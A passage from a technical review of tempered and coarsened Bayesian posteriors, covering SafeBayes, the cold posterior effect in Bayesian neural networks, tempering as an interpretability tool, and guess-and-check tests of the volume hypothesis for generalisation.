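| 0.51 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.96 |
| 0.53 | about 10⁻⁷⁶ | 0.75 |
| 0.56 | about 10⁻³¹¹ | 0.004 |

A frequency of 0.51 is more than six standard deviations from 1/2 in 100,000 tosses, so ordinary Bayes all but rules out a fair coin. In 1,235 tosses, the same frequency would be less than one standard deviation away. The coarsened posterior still rejects a fair coin when the frequency is 0.56, well outside the expected error.

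The coarsened posterior never concentrates fully, because the effective sample size stays below 1,250. Even if the frequency of heads remains exactly 1/2, the probability of a fair coin stays at about 0.97. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate, since more tosses cannot reveal how the recording errors shifted the frequency. But if there were no errors and the true chance of heads were 0.53, the analyst would still give a fair coin a probability of about 0.75, however much data arrived.

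Miller and Dunson simulated a regression in which the true curve bent slightly, but the model was linear in its six inputs (one of them a constant). With 10,000 examples, the ordinary 95% intervals for three of the six coefficients were far from the true values. All six coarsened intervals contained the true values, but the interval for the most important coefficient was much wider than necessary. The analyst also has to choose α, and the paper gives no way to learn it from the data.

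Coarsening helps most when the class contains models of increasing complexity. In another of their simulations, the data came from two lopsided clusters, and the model was a mixture of symmetric Gaussians. Two Gaussians could not reproduce the exact shapes, so the ordinary posterior favoured more and more clusters as data accumulated. The coarsened posterior, with α = 100, still favoured two clusters at 10,000 data points. The ordinary posterior fitted the distribution better, so its extra clusters are a problem only if the goal is to count the groups. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* uses coarsening for a similar purpose, in a model of mutation counts where the number of underlying patterns is unknown.

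A posterior that stays spread out can also give better predictions. In the class {A, B, C} with a true chance of 0.8, the ordinary posterior concentrates on B and predicts 0.75. With α = 20, the coarsened posterior settles at about 0.01 on A, 0.80 on B and 0.19 on C, and predicts 0.776. This prediction is 0.002 nats from the truth, compared with 0.007 for B alone. But if B were exactly correct, the permanent weight on A and C would generally make the prediction worse.

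### A regression in which ordinary Bayes chooses badly

Coarsening lowers β in proportion to 1/n once n is large, so the typical excess loss levels off at about λ/α. A constant β below 1 is a milder change. The typical excess loss λ/(βn) still shrinks to zero as n grows, but it is larger at every n than with β = 1. Grünwald and van Ommen found a regression problem in which this change makes a large difference.

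In the simplest version, the model predicts y from x with a polynomial of any degree up to 50, plus Gaussian noise with the same variance at every x. In the true process, a fair coin toss determines how each example is generated. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The best model in the class is the flat line y = 0, which is also the true mean of y at every x. The class is wrong only in assuming constant noise, since the examples at the origin have none.

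Although those examples lie exactly on the right line, after 100 examples the ordinary posterior preferred complicated curves that followed the noise. In the main experiment, which used up to 50 separate inputs instead of powers of x, its squared error was about three times that of the best model until around n = 100. Allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 delayed the drop in error. Ordinary Bayes did well with either limit when the noise really was constant.

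This happens because the class is not convex. Many complicated curves pass close to the origin but disagree elsewhere, so the average of their predictions is narrow at x = 0 and wider at other inputs. No single member of the class can have noise that varies like this. Compared with the best member, the mixture reduces log-loss on the examples at the origin by more than it increases it on the rest, so it predicts better overall. In one run, its total log-loss was more than 30 nats lower by about 90 examples. If the model and prior were right, the probability of such a lead would be below e⁻³⁰.

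Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression". Ordinary Bayes still does well by its own standard, log-loss, and they say that someone interested only in log-loss should keep β = 1. The failure affects people who want the average of y, or a reliable estimate of the squared error, and who expect a good log-loss to guarantee these. That expectation is correct for each member of the class but not for mixtures of members.

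The small class {A, B, C} helps explain why a lower β works. If B is exactly correct, the likelihood ratio of C to B on one label averages 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4, which is 1. The average stays at 1 for any number of labels, so by Markov's inequality C's likelihood is rarely much higher than B's. If the true chance is 0.8, the average becomes 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 1.04. After 1,000 labels, it is about 10¹⁷, even though C's likelihood is almost always far lower than B's. The average is so large because of rare data sets on which C does very well.

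One such rival does little harm. But a large class contains very many bad members, each favoured by different accidents in the data, and some of them may be ahead on any particular data set. Raising each ratio to the power 0.4 brings the average for C down to 0.999 per label, so it no longer grows. Grünwald and van Ommen likewise describe a problem-dependent critical value of β below which the posterior behaves well.

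Their method for finding a suitable β, called SafeBayes, goes through the data in order:

1. For each candidate β, compute the tempered posterior from the examples so far.
2. Draw one member of the class from it and use that member alone to predict the next example.
3. Add up the expected log-loss of these predictions, averaged over the random draws.
4. Choose the β with the lowest total.

Single members do not benefit from mixing, so a high score requires individual members to predict well. For the polynomials, the method chose a β of about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the flat line. In the experiment with separate inputs, it needed roughly twice as many examples as when the model was correct, as expected if half of the examples carry little information. The usual Bayesian approach of scoring each β by the log-loss of the averaged prediction tends to choose a value near 1 and does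 not solve the problem.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose the example to be difficult, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. When the easy examples lay near the origin instead of exactly on it, the effects were the same but smaller. With a finite number of inputs, ordinary Bayes eventually recovered. The experiments suggest, but do not prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs.

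A lower β is not always better either. Li and Luo study tempering in a procedure that repeatedly fits a model and uses it to choose the next experiment. In their performance bounds, tempering reduces the error from noise, but another term can offset this benefit when β is very small, because the model then learns too little from each observation.

### Which parts of a network survive tempering

Varying β can also help us study a network. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, argues that we can interpret a neural network only at a given level of precision. Counts of short word sequences account for most of a large language model's reduction in loss, but nobody would call them an explanation of the model. At the other extreme, a full account of the weights would have to include every accidental detail left by training. Vaintrob suggests degrading the network to a chosen loss and checking which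 findings about how it works still hold.

*The generalization phase diagram* uses French verbs to illustrate what such a procedure should reveal. A program can conjugate regular verbs with one general rule, but it must store each irregular verb separately. Both kinds of knowledge reduce errors on new text, so comparing training loss with test loss does not separate them. But if memory is limited, it is better to keep the rule and drop the exceptions.

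The post also gives an artificial task in which a program must recognise ten-letter strings that begin with certain prefixes. With an alphabet of 100 letters, there is one special prefix of length one, 100 of length two, 10,000 of length three, and so on. The prefixes of each length together cover 1% of all strings. A program that always answers "no" is wrong 10% of the time. Storing the one-letter prefix reduces this to 9%, storing 100 more prefixes reduces it to 8%, and reducing it to 7% takes another 10,000. The minimum complexity needed therefore rises steeply as the permitted error falls.

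We cannot observe the fine end of this scale with limited data. With a million training strings, a prefix of length three covers about one of them, so learning the prefix improves the training score no more than memorising that string, and learning a longer prefix is less worthwhile than memorising an example.

In *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, Vaintrob treats a network as a collection of circuits, or parts that each do one job. Each circuit has a complexity and an effect on the loss, and tempering should remove the circuits with the least benefit per unit of complexity first. The formula for the tempered posterior leads to the same order. Suppose a circuit lowers the average loss by Δ, and networks that contain it have e⁻ᶜ times the prior mass of otherwise similar networks that do not. The tempered odds that the circuit is present are then

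exp(βnΔ − C)

so it tends to survive while βn is above C/Δ. Suppose there are 100,000 examples, a general rule has C = 200 and Δ = 0.1, and an exception has C = 15 and Δ = 0.001. The exception drops out when β falls below 0.15, and the rule remains until β falls below 0.02, even though it is far more complex. A circuit that memorises one example and saves ℓ nats on it has Δ = ℓ/n, so it survives only if βℓ exceeds C, however large n is.

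*Memorization-generalization in practice* turns this into an experimental recipe. The researcher starts from a trained network and runs a sampling algorithm that adds random noise to the weights while keeping the loss near a level set by the temperature. This temperature corresponds roughly to 1/(βn). An interpretability finding should disappear if it depended on circuits that the noise has destroyed. The researcher can also estimate a learning coefficient at each temperature. If V(ε) = ε^λ, then λ equals βn times the average excess loss, or (βn)² times its variance, and Vaintrob's recipe uses roughly the variance. If the picture is right, the estimate should stay level over ranges of temperature and jump when the noise has destroyed one group of circuits and begins to destroy the next.

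Changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, so it cannot change the learning coefficient λ, which is defined in the limit of zero tolerance. But an estimate of λ at a positive temperature can differ from that limit. One example is the loss w₁² + 10⁻⁶w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1. At a temperature of 10⁻⁴, w₂ changes the loss by at most 1% of the temperature, so the estimate depends almost entirely on w₁ and is about 1/2. At 10⁻⁸, both weights affect the estimate, which is 1, the same as the limit. Sweeping the temperature therefore measures how fast V(ε) shrinks at different tolerances.

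Vaintrob calls the collection of circuits a cartoon. Real circuits depend on one another and fade gradually, and a language model probably contains millions of overlapping behaviours, so distinct jumps may appear only in small networks. Circuits also need not disappear in the reverse of the order in which training finds them. Tempering removes circuits according to their benefit relative to their complexity, whereas training tends to find simple circuits first, even inefficient ones. On some problems, such as computing the parity of many bits, an efficient general solution exists but ordinary training cannot find it in a reasonable time.

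## What temperature experiments on neural networks found

Since 2020, several groups have reported that neural networks predict better with β above 1, which amounts to counting each observation more than once. This is called the cold posterior effect. An analyst who doubts that any network is exactly correct has a reason to do the opposite and set β below 1, as coarsening and SafeBayes do. Researchers disagree about what causes the effect and whether it is evidence about the hypothesis class.

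### The original experiments

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied two networks. ResNet-20, an image classifier, learned to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes from 50,000 training images. A smaller text network learned from 20,000 IMDB film reviews to predict whether a review was favourable. For values of β from 1 to 10,000, they drew networks from the tempered posterior, with both the prior and the likelihood raised to the power β, and averaged the networks' predictions. They used an approximate sampler, which follows the slope of the loss on small batches of data and adds random noise.

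On both tasks, β = 1 did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-loss improved markedly once β exceeded 10. Even β = 10,000 beat the ordinary network, which labelled 92.22% of the test images correctly. On the reviews, the best values of β were between about 5 and 100.

Earlier work had shown signs of the effect. Wenzel and colleagues list four papers that had sampled from deep networks with β above 1, two of them by accident, and say they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at β = 1.

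They plotted accuracy against temperature. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) used the same setup in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, and a preprint of the paper gives figures for CIFAR-10. They ran the experiment with and without data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped and shifted versions of the training images.

| Method | Accuracy with augmentation | Accuracy without |
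|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.9% | 84.9% |
| β = 1 | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Best β from a search | 92.8% | 89.9% |

With augmentation, cooling the posterior adds 4.4 percentage points. Without it, cooling adds 0.8 points, and β = 1 already beats ordinary training.

### A more accurate sampler

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior density and corrects numerical errors with an accept-or-reject step. Given enough time, it samples from the exact posterior, but it requires a huge amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps, each step used the whole training set of 40,960 images, and the full run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

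On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, the averaged prediction at β = 1 had better accuracy and log-loss than both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. It also beat the alternatives on the film reviews. When Izmailov and colleagues varied the temperature on the reviews, β = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-loss of the values they tried.

None of these runs used augmentation, because random changes to the images leave no fixed likelihood to sample from. To study augmentation, Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues. The cold posterior effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off, so they called it largely an artifact of augmentation, a conclusion that depends on that code's approximate sampler.

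Augmentation also doesn't explain the film review results, because Wenzel and colleagues found a strong effect there without it. The two groups used the same text network but different samplers and prior variances (1 and 1/40), and either difference could explain their disagreement. Ng and colleagues, who found a small gain from cooling without augmentation, also used an approximate sampler.

The Hamiltonian runs are the best evidence about exact posteriors, but they are imperfect. Separate runs gave closely matching values for about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 but sampled different regions for some of the weights. The good results at β = 1 hold only for test data that resemble the training data. On heavily corrupted images, the averaged prediction did worse than a single ordinary network, and a higher β helped considerably.

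### A cold effect in a class that contains the truth

If the true network were a random draw from the analyst's prior, β = 1 would give the lowest expected log-loss. That expectation is an average over all the networks that could have been drawn, so another β can do better for a particular true network, even if the hypothesis class contains it.

Suppose that an analyst uses the class {A, B, C} with its usual prior, and that C is exactly correct, so the label 1 has a probability of 0.9. The analyst sees four labels and predicts the fifth. If the analyst tempers only the likelihood, the expected log-loss is 0.378 nats at β = 1 and 0.367 at β = 2. The colder posterior (β = 2) does better because the prior favours B, and counting the data twice moves probability to C faster. If the true hypothesis were instead drawn from the prior, β = 1 would give the lower average loss.

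A best β above 1 is therefore not proof of misspecification. Whether it is a sign of it depends on which explanation is right.

### Curated labels and overstated noise

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the effect to how people build benchmark datasets. Several annotators check each label, so the labels that remain are much less noisy than one person's judgement.

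Suppose two annotators label each image independently, each choosing label 1 with B's probability of 0.75, and the dataset keeps only the images on which they agree. The probability that an image is kept with label 1 is 0.5625, and the probability that it is kept with label 0 is 0.0625. These are the squares of B's probabilities for the two labels, so an analyst who models the whole process uses a likelihood with β = 2. Of the images kept, 90% have label 1.

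On this account, the class is misspecified for the benchmark's labels, but the networks may still describe individual annotators well. The mistake is in the assumption about how labels enter the dataset, and a better likelihood would correct it.

Kapoor and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023), argue more broadly that the standard likelihood for classification gives the analyst no direct way to specify how noisy the labels are, so tempering serves that purpose. This also implies that the hypothesis class is misspecified, whatever the source of the error.

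Ng and colleagues show how β can represent the noise level. They raise each network's output probabilities to the power β and rescale them to sum to one. At β = 2, the probabilities that A, B and C give to the label 1 become 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. They move the scaling factors into the prior, which then depends on the training inputs and favours confident networks. The tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for the sharpened networks only with this altered prior.

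The sharpened outputs generally predicted better than the original ones on three regression datasets and on the MNIST digits, but not on CIFAR-10, where the cold effect is best known. This suggests that overstated noise is not the whole explanation, because if it were, sharpening should have improved predictions on CIFAR-10 too. Pitas and Arbel also point out that cooling still helps in experiments without curation or augmentation and with suitably modified likelihoods.

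### Augmented data

Data augmentation makes it unclear how much data the analyst has. If a network trains on ten versions of a photograph, counting the photograph once may understate the evidence, but the versions are not ten independent observations. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a higher β may be reasonable because the network has trained on more data. On this explanation, the problem is in the calculation, since the function the sampler uses is no longer a proper likelihood of the original images, and nothing follows about the hypothesis class.

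Two groups tried to account for augmentation in the likelihood. Ng and colleagues report that Kapoor and colleagues worked out how augmentation changes the power on the likelihood, but that correcting for this did not completely remove the effect. Nabarro and colleagues (2022) constructed a valid likelihood for augmented data, and the effect persisted. Ng and colleagues also found that the best β rose gradually with the strength of augmentation. Augmentation strengthens the effect, but it does not seem to be the only cause.

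### Poor priors

A prior can be poor even if the hypothesis class contains a very good network. The problem is then how the prior spreads probability over the class, and the class itself need not be misspecified.

Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from their Gaussian prior and ran them on the training images. A typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every image, which is implausible for photographs of different things. They also tried prior variances from 0.001 to 10, but the best β stayed well above 1 each time.

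The shape of the prior seems to matter more. Ng and colleagues describe experiments by Fortuin and colleagues (2022) with heavy-tailed priors, which allow more very large weights than a Gaussian does. These priors removed the cold effect, with β = 1 giving the best accuracy and log-loss, but predictions were generally worse than those of a cold posterior with a Gaussian prior. Izmailov and colleagues, however, found little difference between priors in their Hamiltonian runs. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic one.

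van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, tested the prior in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. They used Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the total future reward from each action. On four simplified Atari games, scores rose as the posterior became colder, even on the game for which they had tuned the settings at β = 1. There were no annotators and no augmentation, so neither can explain this result.

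Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior improved scores at β = 1. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks, with a separate distribution for each layer, improved scores further and almost closed the gap between β = 1 and an infinitely cold posterior in three games. This learned prior barely changed the scores of the infinitely cold posterior.

They also tested the usual likelihood, which assumes that errors in the reward estimates are Gaussian, and statistical tests rejected it in every environment. They then fitted a likelihood to the errors of an already trained agent and used it with the learned prior. In one game the new agent learned nothing. In the others, β = 1 now beat the infinitely cold posterior, but both scored far below agents that used the learned prior without the fitted likelihood. The fitted likelihood had a sharp peak, which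 makes training difficult, and the errors change as the agent learns. The experiment supports a faulty likelihood as one cause of the cold posterior's advantage, but the evidence is weak because the correction damaged learning so badly. All these results come from an approximate sampler.

### Underfitting

The typical excess training loss is λ/(βn), so a large network could fit its training data too loosely at β = 1. If λ were 5,000 and there were 50,000 images, the excess would be 0.1 nats at β = 1 and 0.01 nats at β = 10, assuming the scaling law holds at those tolerances. Wenzel and colleagues found that the best β was higher for deeper and wider networks, as expected if more weights meant a larger λ.

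Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied flatness, give a test for this, which Ng and colleagues report. It follows from differentiating the log-loss of the averaged prediction when only the likelihood is tempered. For a fresh example,

change in loss per unit of β = n × (average training loss after updating on the example − average training loss before)

Both averages are over the posterior and use only the original n training examples. If learning from a fresh example usually improves the fit to the old ones, the right-hand side is negative on average, so raising β slightly will improve predictions. β = 1 can be the best choice only if fresh examples leave the average fit to the old ones unchanged.

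This condition describes when cooling helps, but not why the posterior underfits. When C is the truth in the small class, the prior causes the underfitting, although the class is correct. A likelihood that assumes too much noise would also cause underfitting, but then the class would be misspecified.

### Errors in the approximation

Wenzel and colleagues tested whether errors in their sampler could explain why β = 1 predicted worse than larger values. They changed the batch size from 32 to 256, and the best β for ResNet-20 stayed above 1. They estimated how well an infinite number of samples would predict, and β = 1 still did worse. They also generated artificial data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that β = 1 had to be best on average, and compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The two agreed, and both did best at β = 1. But those networks had only ten units per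 layer, so the comparison does not establish that the sampler is accurate for ResNet-20.

Cruder approximations can create a cold effect. Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in which all weights are independent, usually a Gaussian. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved that in linear regression this approximation makes predictions underconfident for inputs like the training data, although statisticians generally expect it to make a model overconfident. Their proof assumes that the prior and the likelihood are both correct.

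The problem arises when the data determine a combination of weights but not each weight separately. For example, if all the inputs to a regression are always equal to one another, only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. The exact posterior is then narrow for the sum and wide in every other direction. The mean-field approximation uses independent Gaussians, which cannot represent the resulting correlations between the weights. If the data reduce the exact variance of a typical prediction to 0.5% of its prior value, the mean-field approximation reduces it to 1% with two weights, but only to 84% with 1,024 weights.

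In this example, β = 168 would give the mean-field version with 1,024 weights the same predictive variance as the exact posterior at β = 1. Here β applies to both the prior and the likelihood, which leaves the average prediction unchanged. Cooling helps by correcting the approximation, so its success is not evidence for or against the hypothesis class. For inputs unlike the training data, the mean-field variance can be too small, and β below 1 may be better. Odgers and colleagues found this pattern in regressions on real data. Their evidence from neural networks is preliminary. Of two networks trained on a sine curve, the larger was much less certain in its predictions where it had training data.

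In a network with more than one layer, the mean-field approximation can also get the average prediction wrong. Zhang and Randrianarisoa studied linear networks with one hidden layer of M units and tempered only the likelihood. Without tempering, the approximation reverts to the prior as M grows. β must grow in proportion to √M to recover the exact posterior's average prediction, but in proportion to M to recover its variance. None of the power-law schedules they considered recovers both.

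In the simulation, the exact posterior's prediction in the limit of large M had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25. The schedule that recovered the mean left the variance near its prior value of 0.5, while the one that recovered the variance gave a mean of about 2.05, the same as a least-squares fit with no prior. For such networks, a well-chosen β makes the approximation more useful but does not turn it into the exact posterior.

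### The argument from PAC-Bayes

Pitas and Arbel doubt that an ideal prior and likelihood would make temperature unnecessary. People judge networks by their performance on new data, and Bayes' rule does not directly minimise a bound on that. PAC-Bayes bounds do limit expected loss, and one version has this form:

average expected loss ≤ average training loss + [KL divergence from the prior + other terms] / (βn)

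The analyst chooses the distribution on networks over which the averages are taken. For a fixed β, the tempered posterior minimizes the bound, but the other terms also depend on β. The bound does not guarantee that β = 1 is the best choice for a finite dataset, even if the class contains the truth.

They tested this with the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian around one trained network, with a shape that depends on how steeply the loss rises. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets. The most extreme cooling, which shrinks the Gaussian to the trained network, nearly always gave the best accuracy. The best β for log-loss could be below, equal to or above 1, depending on the dataset.

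In another experiment, they compared ten trained networks with similar errors, using the same data, prior variance and β for each. After they placed a Gaussian around each network's weights, the test errors differed considerably at some values of β. In their analysis of a simplified network, the bound also depends on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights and on the distance of those weights from the prior's centre. They conclude that temperature cannot simply correct a misspecified prior or likelihood, since both were the same for all ten networks.

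The experiment shows this for Laplace approximations. It is weaker evidence about exact posteriors, because an exact posterior does not depend on which trained network the analyst started from. The bounds are also often loose, as Pitas and Arbel acknowledge, and they limit the average loss of individual networks, whereas an averaged prediction can have a lower loss.

### Large samples and choosing β

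With enough data, the choice of β may hardly matter. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) that tempering has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples, once the posterior has concentrated. For example, in the class {A, B, C} with a true chance of 0.8, B leads C by an average of 37β nats after 1,000 labels, which is 18 nats at β = 1/2 and 74 nats at β = 2. The prediction is almost exactly 0.75 in both cases.

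A formula from Watanabe, quoted by Ng and colleagues, gives the same result for regular models. If the class contains the truth, then for any β the averaged prediction's expected loss exceeds the minimum by about d/(2n), where d is the number of weights. For singular models, the corresponding term includes a second quantity that depends on β in an unknown way. Ng and colleagues also note that the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues does not cover neural networks, or models with more weights than data. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 is an example, since 50,000 images is not a large sample relative to its number of weights.

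The usual way to choose β is to sample at many temperatures and compare the results on held-out data. Ng and colleagues propose a cheaper method:

1. Sharpen or flatten the network's output probabilities with an adjustable β.
2. Train the weights and β together to give the observed answers the highest probability, and stop when the fit to a validation set no longer improves.
3. Sample from the posterior once, at the value of β that training found.

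For ResNet-20, finding β took 35 minutes and sampling took 327, compared with 3,270 minutes for a search over ten temperatures. On CIFAR-10, the method was as accurate as the search, at 92.8% with data augmentation and 89.9% without. The theoretical justification covers only linear regression with Gaussian noise, and the experiments used only Gaussian priors.

Ng and colleagues also explain why statisticians who worry about misspecification recommend a low β, while people who train networks prefer a high one. The statisticians often want the posterior to concentrate on the best single member of the class, and they usually work with regular models and small, noisy datasets. People who train networks want the averaged prediction to have a low log-loss, and they use large datasets with very little label noise. A β that guarantees concentration may make the averaged prediction worse, because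 it loses the advantage a mixture can have over the best single network.

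## Whether prior mass explains generalisation

Most people train a network by running gradient descent from random weights until it fits the training data, without ever computing a posterior. The trained network usually predicts new data well, even though the same architecture could fit the training data and fail on nearly everything else. One proposed explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that training finds networks that generalise well because together they have far more prior mass than the networks that fit but generalise poorly.

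### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that training samples from the posterior. The probability that a training run ends at a particular function then equals that function's share of the prior mass of all networks that fit the training data. If two functions fit the data and have posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, about two thirds of runs should end at the first.

In the weaker form of the hypothesis, the low-loss region that training reaches depends roughly on the regions' masses, but also on the starting weights, step size and other details. This form gives no firm prediction of which of two regions training will reach if their masses differ by a factor of two, but it does if they differ by a factor of 10⁴⁰. Scherlis and Belrose treat relative volume as the main influence, apart from the loss, on the kinds of network that gradient descent produces. They consider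 the strongest version of the hypothesis unrealistic.

Both forms are claims about how training behaves. Explaining generalisation requires a second claim, that networks that generalise well have most of the mass among those that fit the training data. Pakman and colleagues use the name "volume hypothesis" for roughly this second claim alone. Either claim can be false while the other is true. Training could sample faithfully from a posterior made up mostly of networks that generalise badly, or it could reliably find networks that generalise well even though they are rare.

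### The choice of threshold

Whether networks that generalise have most of the posterior mass depends on what counts as fitting the training data. A training-loss threshold admits both networks that memorised the training examples and networks that learned the rule behind them. The threshold posterior keeps the prior odds between any two networks that pass, so it gives more probability to whichever kind has more prior mass among them.

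Suppose generalising networks with an excess training loss of at most ε have a prior mass of 10⁻²⁰ε¹⁰, while memorising networks have a mass of 10⁻¹⁰ε¹⁵. The generalising networks get 2% of new examples wrong, and the memorising networks get 40%.

| Threshold ε | Generalising mass | Memorising mass | Generalising share | Expected error of a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.00001 | 40% |
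| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁵ | 0.99999 | 2% |

The prior and the data are the same in every row, but tightening the threshold reverses which kind dominates. The generalising networks have less mass at loose thresholds but lose it more slowly, because their λ is 10 instead of 15. The ordinary posterior makes the same switch as data accumulate, since its typical tolerance is about λ/n. With these masses, the two kinds are equally probable at about 1,300 examples. (Real memorising networks would have more to memorise as the data grew, so their mass would not stay fixed.)

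If some training labels are wrong, tightening the threshold can instead favour memorisation. Suppose five of 100 yes-or-no labels are wrong, networks that follow the true rule have a prior mass of 10⁻¹⁰, and each exception a network stores divides that mass by 100,000. Almost all the remaining prior belongs to memorising networks and is spread evenly over the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings. If the threshold allows five errors, the rule-following networks keep their mass of 10⁻¹⁰, while the memorising networks that meet the threshold have only 6 × 10⁻²³. If it allows none, the rule-following networks must also store five exceptions, which reduces their mass to 10⁻³⁵. The memorising networks that fit every label then have 8 × 10⁻³¹, about 79,000 times as much.

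### Drawing random weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, tested the hypothesis with a procedure they call guess and check. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, kept the network if it labelled every training example correctly, and otherwise drew again. The networks they kept were samples from the zero-error posterior, obtained without gradient descent.

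Each task was to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The network was LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. It is flexible enough to fit the training examples while misclassifying all 10,000 test examples.

For comparison, Chiang and colleagues trained networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small random batches of data. Once a ReLU network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the log-loss without changing any predicted label, so they normalised each layer's weights before calculating the loss. At similar normalised losses, the random networks were about as accurate as the trained ones, and networks with lower losses were more accurate. Gradient-free searches also reached similar accuracy with larger training sets and more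 classes, but those searches move through weight space step by step, so Chiang and colleagues do not count them as direct support for the volume hypothesis.

The result depends on grouping the networks by loss. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most random networks that fit the training data have higher losses. Their evidence therefore covers only narrow bands of loss within the zero-error set, and does not show that a typical member of the whole set generalises as well as a trained network.

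Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the original experiment, which started SGD from weights between −1 and 1. They produced 2,000 LeNets by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With those starting weights, SGD's average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for random networks. Such large weights make a network very confident, so once it gets every training example right, its loss is close to zero and learning almost stops. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale made no difference to the random networks, because multiplying all the weights in one of their layers by a positive number doesn't change the labels they predict.

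They also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the training examples, and further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. With so few examples, networks that generalise well seem to hold only a small share of the prior mass on networks that fit, but SGD still reaches them.

The choice of loss also affected the conclusions about network size. Wider random networks generalised better at a fixed value of Chiang and colleagues' normalised loss, but worse at a fixed value of the loss Peleg and Hein preferred, which divides a network's output by an estimate of how steeply it can change with the input. The two losses define different tolerance sets in the same weight space. When networks were not grouped by loss, width made little difference to random networks but helped SGD considerably.

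Adding layers made the random networks less accurate. The accuracy of networks trained with SGD either fell too or did not change, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

### Larger training sets

Guess and check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen examples because hardly any random draws fit them. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more data by adapting methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. They found that, at low training loss, the most common kinds of network generally generalised better than networks trained by SGD, especially in narrow architectures. According to Pakman and colleagues, this advantage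 disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement with Peleg and Hein. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to count binary weight settings for three architectures on ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. For each training set, they found the test accuracy shared by the largest number of settings with no training errors, which is roughly what a random draw from those settings would achieve. The results for their basic architecture follow, where "gradient descent" means training on the whole dataset at each step.

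| Dataset | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The gap in accuracy was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for all three architectures, although it sometimes widened between 300 and 600. The mass also concentrated in a narrower range of test accuracies as the data grew.

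On MNIST, the ratio of the random networks' errors to those of gradient descent rose from 1.7 with 30 examples to 2.2 with 600. Part of the narrowing in accuracy therefore comes from both methods approaching 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient-based training was still ahead in every comparison at 600 examples. Nobody has run this experiment with the tens of thousands of examples that people normally use, and the longest run took 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

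### A proof for matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky et al., 2025) mathematically analyses a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. A learner has partial information about an unknown matrix and models it as a product of weight matrices, in some versions with a nonlinear function between them. The width is the size of the inner matrices, and the depth is the number of matrices in the product.

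They proved that guess and check generalises worse as width increases, which they describe as the first standard case in which it is provably inferior to gradient descent. They also proved that it generalises better as depth increases, and their experiments confirmed both trends.

Suppose, for example, that the unknown matrix is two-by-two, every entry is 1, and the learner sees three of the four entries. At width 1, the model is a column of two weights times a row of two weights, so the product of its top-left and bottom-right entries always equals the product of the other two. Any width-1 model that fits the three visible entries therefore also gets the fourth right.

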